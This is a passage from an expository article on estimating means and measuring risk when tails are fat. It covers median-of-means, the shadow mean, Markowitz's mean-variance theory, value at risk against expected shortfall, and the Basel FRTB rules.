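Research since 2025 has widened the choice of estimators. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) proves a similar bound for the trimmed mean when the data have a finite moment of order p, with p between 1 and 2. According to *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025), Kock and Preinerstorfer extended the version that pulls extreme values back to a limit, so that it covers infinite variance and deliberately corrupted data. Van Parys and Zwart found the best constant for p in this range.

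Lee and Valiant conclude that normal-style accuracy is possible if and only if the variance is finite. In practice, though, the guarantees weaken gradually as α falls towards 2, because they are all multiples of σ, which grows without limit.

### A good estimate without an error bar

Because σ is usually unknown, nobody can calculate how accurate an estimate of the mean is, even when it is accurate. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) starts from a theorem that Bahadur and Savage published in 1956. For any rule that turns a sample into a finite interval for the mean, one can choose a distribution with finite variance that makes the probability of the interval containing the mean as close to zero as one likes. This happens because a very distant value with a tiny probability can move the mean anywhere, and almost no sample will include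 that value.

Hammouda and colleagues therefore measure how much of the variance comes from values moderate enough to appear in a sample of size n. Multiplying this share by n gives an "effective sample size", which determines how short a reliable interval can be. At δ = 5%, a thousand observations have an effective sample size of about 930 if they come from Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and about 150 if they come from a Pareto distribution with α = 2.1. Constructing the interval requires assuming a minimum for the share in advance, because no method can adapt to its true value.

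A guarantee on the error can be correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose one insurance policy in a million leads to a claim of $1 million and the rest lead to none. The mean claim is $1 and the standard deviation is $1,000. With 100,000 policies in 111 blocks, median-of-means is practically certain to give $0. This is well within the guaranteed error of $67, but an insurer who set premiums by it would go bankrupt. The plain average is also a poor estimate, since it gives $0 about 90% of the time and usually $10 otherwise, but it is right on average.

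### Calculating the mean from a fitted tail

Median-of-means assumes nothing about how moderate values are related to extreme ones, so it can't be used to infer anything about extremes missing from the sample. Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo instead assume that the tail follows a power law, estimate its exponent from the large values in the sample, and calculate the mean from the fitted curve.

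Assuming a particular distribution can reduce the error a lot if the assumption is right. A Pareto distribution with minimum 1 has mean α/(α − 1), so one can estimate α by applying the Hill estimator to all the observations and then calculate the mean from that estimate. With α = 1.5, the mean is 3 and the variance is infinite. For 10,000 observations, the calculated mean is off by about 0.05 on average and the plain average by about 0.16. For a million, the errors are 0.005 and 0.034. The calculated mean converges at the rate of 1/√n, faster than the limit for p = 1.5 allows, because that limit applies to estimators that must work for every distribution with a given moment, and this one has to work only for Pareto distributions.

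The calculation becomes unstable near α = 1. With α = 1.1 and 100 observations, about one in six estimates of α is 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean. *How to (Not) Estimate Gini Coefficients for Fat Tailed Variables* (2015) avoids this problem by excluding exponents of 1 or less, which amounts to assuming a finite mean.

Real data usually follow a power law only beyond some threshold u, if at all. One can then average the observations below u and replace the average of those above it with the power law's mean, uα/(α − 1). Because the power law is only approximate at any finite threshold, the result is biased. *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (2012) corrects for this when the variance is infinite, and compares its estimator with one that Peng published in 2001. *Semiparametric Exponential Families for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2013) also joins a fitted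 tail to the observed data below a threshold. When the mean is finite, the variance is infinite and the thresholds are well chosen, its estimate converges faster than one that caps extreme values. The faster convergence depends on assuming that the data have the same tail exponent as a known reference distribution.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, consider quantities such as war deaths, for which the fitted α can be below 1. The fit then implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because deaths cannot exceed the world's population. If L is the smallest possible value and H the largest, they transform each observation Y into

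Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Z is almost equal to Y when Y is far below H, and it has no upper limit. They fit a power-law tail to Z above a threshold, transform the fitted curve back, and calculate the mean of Y, which is always finite. They call this mean the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data. The standard deviation of 308 million for large wars came from the same transformation. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the transformation to pandemic deaths.

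The physicist Álvaro Corral, in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), objects that the transformation is arbitrary because there are infinitely many alternatives, each with a different mean. Suppose losses start at 1, cannot exceed 100,000 and otherwise follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8. Taleb and Cirillo's transformation gives a mean of 42. Cutting the distribution off at 100,000 and rescaling the rest gives 36, and counting every larger loss as exactly 100,000 gives 46.

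Errors in the exponent and the upper limit matter more. With 100 observations, the standard error of α is about 0.08. An exponent of 0.7 would raise the mean from 42 to 92, and one of 0.9 would reduce it to 21. Raising the upper limit to a million would increase the mean from 42 to 69. But the plain average is no more reliable. Only one loss in 100 exceeds 316, and losses below that contribute only about 9 to the mean, so the average of 100 observations is usually far too low.

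## Variance as a measure of risk

Investors use variance to choose between risks as well as to describe them. The American economist Harry Markowitz made this a standard method. His *Portfolio Selection* (1952) proposed that an investor should want a high expected return and a low variance of return.

Markowitz first rejected the rule of maximising expected return alone, because an investor who followed it would put everything into the one share with the highest expected return. People do diversify, and sensibly, so a rule that never leads to diversification must be wrong. He also rejected the idea that the law of large numbers makes a portfolio safe once it holds enough shares. Returns are too closely correlated, and he wrote that "Diversification cannot eliminate all variance".

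If shares make up fractions w₁, w₂ and so on of a portfolio, its mean and variance are

μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ and σ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of shares i and j, or the variance of share i when i = j. Take two shares that each have a standard deviation of 20%, with half the money in each. The portfolio has a standard deviation of 14.1% if the shares are uncorrelated and 19.0% if their correlation is 0.8. This is why, in Markowitz's example, sixty railway shares diversify a portfolio less well than the same number spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing.

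A portfolio is efficient if no other offers a higher mean for the same variance or a lower variance for the same mean. Markowitz left the choice among efficient portfolios to the investor. He thought the rule suited investment better than speculation, because someone who cares only about the mean and variance, and dislikes variance, never accepts a fair bet. The third moment, which is large and positive for a lottery ticket, may attract people who do accept one.

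### Utility and growth

The 1952 paper gives little reason for choosing variance over other measures of spread. Markowitz supplied one, based on expected utility, in the later chapters of a book of 1959. Economists describe a person's attitude to risk by a function u that assigns a value to each level of wealth, and assume that the person chooses whatever has the highest average u. For someone who dislikes risk, each extra unit of wealth adds less than the one before, so the second derivative u″ is negative. Near the mean μ,

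u(X) ≈ u(μ) + u′(μ)(X − μ) + ½u″(μ)(X − μ)²

The middle term averages zero, which leaves

E[u(X)] ≈ u(μ) + u″(μ)σ²/2

The mean deviation does not appear, because over a short range a smooth curve is approximately a straight line plus a parabola. The mean deviation would matter only if the curve had a kink at the mean, as it does for the buyer whose loss is proportional to the error.

The most important special case is growth. Returns on reinvested money multiply, so the long-run growth rate is the mean of ln(1 + R), where R is the return in one period. For small returns ln(1 + R) is about R − R²/2, and its mean is approximately

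μ − σ²/2

Suppose a bet adds 50% to the stake or takes away 40%, with equal probability. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is 45%, so the formula gives a growth rate of 0.05 − 0.2025/2 = −5.1% per round. The true figure is half of ln(1.5 × 0.6), or −5.3%. Someone who bets everything in each of 20 rounds and wins ten of them turns 100 into 35, although the average over all possible outcomes is 265.

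The formula also gives a good estimate of the best stake. If the bettor risks a fraction f of current wealth each time, growth is about 0.05f − 0.101f², which is largest at f = 0.247. The exact answer, given by the Kelly criterion, is 0.25.

The agreement on the growth rate is partly luck, because the third-order and fourth-order terms nearly cancel. The formula fails badly when ruin is possible. Suppose a bet gains 2% with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses the whole stake. The formula gives growth of about +0.5% per round, but anyone who keeps staking everything will eventually go broke.

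### When the mean and variance are enough

In two cases, expected utility depends only on the mean and variance. In the first, utility is quadratic, u(x) = x − bx²/2, so its Taylor series has no terms beyond the second order. This is a strange assumption, because a person with this utility would refuse extra money once their wealth exceeded 1/b.

In the second, the returns have an elliptical distribution, meaning that the contours of equal probability density are ellipses of one shape around one centre. The joint normal distribution is the best-known example. The returns of all portfolios then have distributions of the same shape, differing only in centre and width, so two portfolios with the same mean and standard deviation have identical distributions. Elliptical distributions can have fat tails, as a joint version of Student's t does. But they cannot be lopsided, and under them all the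 shares must become more or less volatile together.

People often object that portfolio theory needs one of these assumptions. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, answers that the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. In practice, it is enough that a careful choice among efficient portfolios comes close to the highest expected utility for a wide variety of risk-averse people.

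Haim Levy and Markowitz tested this in 1979. They treated the past returns of each fund or share as its true distribution, calculated the average utility, and compared it with an approximation that used only the mean and variance. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reports the correlations between the two. For logarithmic utility they were:

| Returns | Correlation |
|---|---|
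| 149 investment funds, annual | 0.997 |
| 97 single shares, annual | 0.880 |
| 97 single shares, monthly | 0.995 |
| 19 portfolios of five or six shares, annual | 0.998 |

The approximation is least accurate where returns are most spread out, as the expansion predicts, but combining only five or six stocks in a portfolio removes most of the error.

For the 149 funds, the correlation between expected utility and its mean-variance approximation was at least 0.997 for every utility function except three of the form −exp(−b(1 + R)). For b = 10 it fell to 0.447. Levy and Markowitz argued that almost nobody has such preferences. A person with b = 10 would take a certain return of 10%, or any certain return above 6.9%, over a coin toss between no gain and a gain of a billion per cent.

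Later work mostly supported using mean and variance to choose portfolios. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* found that, on historical data, the portfolios that maximised expected logarithmic utility were in many cases virtually identical to the ones chosen by mean and variance. Markowitz concedes that the approximation may do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios, which are bought largely with borrowed money.

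*A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* (Whelan, 2026) derives Markowitz's mix of risky assets without assuming quadratic utility or elliptical returns. It expands utility around the wealth the investor would have from the safe asset alone. The best mix of risky assets is then the same for every utility function, and only the amount invested depends on the person. Adding the third-order term, using American returns from 1926 to 2026, raised the share of stocks in a portfolio of stocks and bonds from 40.2% to at most 41.6%. In a portfolio of ten industries, it changed no weight by much more than four percentage points.

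All these tests assume that past returns cover every possible outcome, so they ignore any disaster that did not happen during the sample period. Whelan's derivation also requires finite moments, and if share returns have a tail exponent near 3, the third moment may be infinite. The evidence for the rule is good for diversified portfolios without borrowed money, in conditions like those of the past century, but it cannot show how the rule would perform in a catastrophe worse than any on record.

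### The free ticket

A free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has mean 1 and variance 0.1 × 100 − 1² = 9. The rule "mean minus half the variance" gives it a value of −3.5, so someone who follows the rule would reject the ticket even though it cannot lose money. If the prize were only 2, the mean would be 0.2 and the variance 0.36, giving a value of +0.02. The same person would therefore accept the ticket with a prize of 2 but reject it with a prize of 10.

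The problem extends beyond this rule. If an investor is indifferent between two combinations of mean and standard deviation, one of which is higher in both, there are always two gambles with those means and standard deviations that pay the same amount on a loss, have the same probability of loss, and differ only in the size of the prize. The investor is therefore indifferent between a larger and a smaller prize on otherwise identical terms. This result is named after the economist Karl Borch and is the subject of *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013).

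A defender can reply that the rule was an approximation for small stakes. The factor of one half comes from logarithmic utility, with outcomes measured as fractions of wealth, so a prize of 10 means ten times everything the person owns. For someone with a wealth of 1,000, the ticket has mean 0.001 and variance 0.000009, and under the rule they should accept it. This answers the example, but the defender has to concede that variance is not a reliable measure of risk for large stakes.

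*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* proposes replacing the variance with the mean absolute semideviation, the average shortfall below the mean, where values above the mean have a shortfall of zero. The semideviation equals half the mean deviation. A gamble that never loses can fall short of its mean by no more than the mean, so the mean minus the semideviation is never negative. For the ticket it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. On this test a measure based on absolute deviations does better than variance.

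### Two bets with the same standard deviation

The second example counts against both measures. One bet wins or loses 1 with equal probability. The other loses 10 with probability 1/101 and otherwise gains 0.1. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which for the second bet is (100 + 100 × 0.01)/101. An investor who looks only at the mean and standard deviation cannot tell them apart, even though the second can lose ten times as much.

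The mean deviation does distinguish the two bets, but it ranks them in the wrong order. It is 1 for the fair coin and 20/101, or about 0.2, for the bet with the rare large loss, which makes that bet look about five times safer. This is the best objection to using the mean deviation as a measure of risk.

How much the difference matters depends on wealth. For someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, the coin toss lowers growth by 0.0050 percentage points and the other bet by 0.0054. Variance, which is the same for both bets, is nearly right as a measure of their risk, and the mean deviation is wrong by a factor of five. With a wealth of 11, the reductions are 0.41 and 1.48 percentage points, so the bet with the rare loss is far worse, even though the two standard deviations are equal.

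Taleb answers that spread and exposure to extremes are separate questions. *Four mistakes in quantitative finance*, a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, lists confusing the two as the first mistake. For a given variance, fatter tails mean more quiet days, so a smaller mean deviation correctly describes ordinary movements.

Ignoring interest and any premium for risk, an option that pays the absolute size of the move is worth 1 on the coin toss and 0.2 on the other bet. An option that pays the part of a loss beyond 5 is worth nothing on the coin toss and 5/101, or about 0.05, on the other bet. Traders who expect fat tails can therefore sell the first option and buy the second.

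This answer works well for someone who reports two numbers, but less well for Taleb's proposal to replace the standard deviation with the mean deviation in everyday use, because many readers will see only one number and take it as a measure of risk.

Taleb further objects that reducing variance also reduces the chance of unusually large gains. Reversing the signs of the second bet gives a rare gain of 10 and frequent losses of 0.1. The standard deviation is still 1 and the mean deviation still 0.2, but few people would call the reversed bet equally risky.

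### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Measures of the loss tail address this objection. The 1% value at risk is the smallest level that losses exceed with probability at most 1%. The 1% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

| Measure | ±1 coin toss | Rare loss of 10 | Rare gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean deviation | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
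| 1% value at risk | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% expected shortfall | 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The value at risk of the second bet is negative, which means a gain. The loss of 10 has a probability of 1/101, just under 1%, so it falls outside the limit, and value at risk would be the same if the loss were 10,000. Expected shortfall includes the loss.

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath published *Coherent Measures of Risk*, which treats a risk measure as the amount of capital that makes a position acceptable. They called a measure coherent if it meets four conditions:

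- A position that never does worse than another needs no more capital.
- Adding a sum of cash to a position reduces the capital it needs by that sum.
- Doubling a position doubles the capital.
- Two positions together need no more capital than they do separately.

Value at risk fails the last condition. Two independent bets of the second kind have a 1.97% chance of at least one loss, which is above the 1% limit. The value at risk of the pair is therefore 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, while the separate figures add up to −0.2. A bank could make its reported risk disappear by dividing its positions among separate desks and adding up their figures.

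Expected shortfall meets all four conditions. It meets the last one because the worst 1% of cases for the combined position are also 1% of cases for each part, and each part's average loss over those cases cannot exceed its average loss over its own worst 1%.

A measure built from the standard deviation, such as kσ − μ, meets the last three conditions but fails the first. For any k above 1/3, it requires positive capital of 3k − 1 for the free ticket but none for holding nothing. The semideviation minus the mean is coherent, yet it gives the coin toss a higher risk (0.5) than the rare large loss (0.1). Coherence rules out some absurd results, but a coherent measure can still be insensitive to extreme losses.

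Markowitz challenged advocates of expected shortfall, also called expected tail loss, to say why they reject expected utility or to show that their measure approximates it better than variance does. The two bets suggest that the better approximation depends on how large the stakes are relative to wealth. For someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, the bets are almost equally bad, as variance implies, and expected shortfall exaggerates the difference tenfold. With a wealth of 11, expected shortfall ranks the bets correctly and variance cannot. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank will survive is closer to the second case.

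### The worst value at risk for a given standard deviation

For a normal distribution with mean zero, the 1% value at risk is 2.33σ. Without any assumption about shape, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a loss of kσ or more to 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to 1% gives k² = 99, so

worst-case 1% value at risk = √99 σ ≈ 9.95σ

The worst case has two outcomes, a loss of 9.95σ with probability 1% and a gain of about 0.1σ otherwise. The bet with the rare loss of 10 is the worst case when the probability of the loss is 1/101.

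The same limit holds for expected shortfall, the average loss m in the worst 1% of cases. Since the mean is zero, the other 99% must average a gain of m/99. The variance between these two groups is 0.01m² + 0.99(m/99)² = m²/99. This cannot exceed the total variance σ², so m is at most √99 σ.

A known standard deviation therefore limits the tail, but the limit is more than four times the normal figure. Banks that multiply σ by 2.33 rely on the normal curve, not just the variance. If the distribution is symmetric, Chebyshev's inequality gives a worst case of 7.07σ, or 3.04 times the normal figure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, required them from 1996 to multiply their value at risk by at least three, nearly the same margin. Neither limit helps if σ is wrong, as it probably was for the "25-standard deviation moves" of 2007.

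### What bank rules require

The Basel Committee has since replaced value at risk with expected shortfall. Its rules for trading positions, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), require banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall as the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, based on a period of market stress. For a normal distribution this is 2.34σ, almost the same as the old 1% value at risk, so the change matters only when tails are fat. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, value at risk is 2.62σ and expected shortfall is 2.91σ. Banks still use value at risk to check their models against actual losses.

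Banks without approved models must use a standardised approach. It assigns a risk weight to each exposure and combines the weighted exposures a₁, a₂ and so on within an asset class as

√(Σ aᵢ² + Σ Σ ρᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ)

where the second sum covers all pairs with i different from j, and the regulator sets the correlations ρᵢⱼ. This is the formula for the standard deviation of a sum. Even after the move to expected shortfall, the arithmetic of adding variances remains in the rules.

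Adoption of the new bank risk capital framework is uneven. According to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026), the European Commission decided in June to delay it for three years and watch how the United States and Britain apply the same standards. Bautzer and Wilkes noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the American proposal had no deadline.

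BMO of Canada and UBS of Switzerland already work under the new rules, and both chose the standardised approach rather than internal models (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect that even a revision along American lines would move only a limited number of trading desks to internal models (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

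Europe had not settled its final version of the FRTB reforms by early December. The European Banking Authority, which advises the Commission, was considering changes to one of the tests that models must pass, as Wilkes reported in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (2026). Dealers also wanted a new correlation parameter to give them credit for diversification across asset classes, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026). The dispute is therefore partly about how far the risks of different holdings offset each other, a question Markowitz raised in 1952.

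### Diversification without elliptical distributions

Taleb thinks the assets in a portfolio offset each other much less than portfolio theory implies. He argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the theory is impossible unless returns have an elliptical distribution, and that actual returns do not, because correlations and volatilities keep changing. He concludes that methods based on Markowitz's idea of diversification smooth out daily movements but "fail to reduce the risk", and that leverage makes ruin certain in the long run.

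A version of the book's example shows how this can happen. Two shares each have normal daily returns with a standard deviation of 1%. Their correlation is 0.9 half the time and −0.9 the other half, so over a long period it is zero. An investor who puts half the money in each and assumes independence expects a standard deviation of 0.71%, which is correct over that period. But the portfolio's standard deviation is 0.97% on days when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.22% on the others.

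| Holding | Chance of a fall of 3% or more in a day |
|---|---|
| One share | 1 in 740 |
| Half in each, as the investor calculates it | 1 in 90,000 |
| Half in each, true figure | 1 in 1,900 |
| Half in each, borrowing to bring the standard deviation back to 1% | 1 in 135 |

The investor's calculation understates the danger by a factor of nearly 50, which supports Taleb. The diversified portfolio is still safer than a single share, but by much less than the variance suggests. The error matters most in the last row, where an investor who trusts the lower standard deviation and borrows until it is back at 1% ends up more than five times as likely to suffer a large fall as someone who held one share.

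Fat tails alone do not make diversification useless either. Suppose ten independent shares have returns with a tail exponent of 3. In a portfolio of ten equal parts, a very large loss almost always comes from one share, which has to fall ten times as far to cause the same loss as it would if it were the whole portfolio. A fall that large is 1,000 times less likely, but any of the ten shares could have one, so the portfolio's loss is 100 times less likely than if all the money were in one share. Diversification would be useless at an exponent of 1 and harmful below it, but estimates for shares are well above that.

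Markowitz's reply about sufficient conditions applies to the claim that portfolio theory requires elliptical distributions. Without them, the mean and variance no longer determine everything, but the choice they lead to may still be close to the best one. The two men agree about leverage. Markowitz's lesson from the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management was "Don't highly leverage on the basis of any model or process".

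In Edge's *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, Taleb says that economic tools based on squaring, in which he includes value at risk, are "not valid scientifically" except in rare cases. This is too broad, because value at risk is a quantile, and squares enter only if a bank calculates it by multiplying a standard deviation. Also, the evidence concerns the fourth moment, which depends much more on a single day than the variance does.

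Taleb's alternative is to limit the loss tail directly and leave the rest of the distribution unconstrained. Someone who keeps 80% of a portfolio in safe assets and puts the other 20% into very risky ones, without borrowing, cannot lose more than 20%, whatever the distribution of the risky returns. This "barbell" needs no estimate of σ or α, but the safe assets must actually be safe.

A related strategy is to buy options that pay only after a very large fall in the market, which is profitable if sellers underestimate such falls. In Advisor Perspectives, the economist Michael Edesess fully accepts that fat tails undermine conventional statistics, but calls this strategy highly debatable and almost impossible to test. Empirica, Taleb's first fund of this kind, did well in 2000, then had a run of low returns before it closed in 2005. Its successor, Universa, has done well. When most of the profit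 comes from a few rare events, a few years of results are weak evidence about the strategy.
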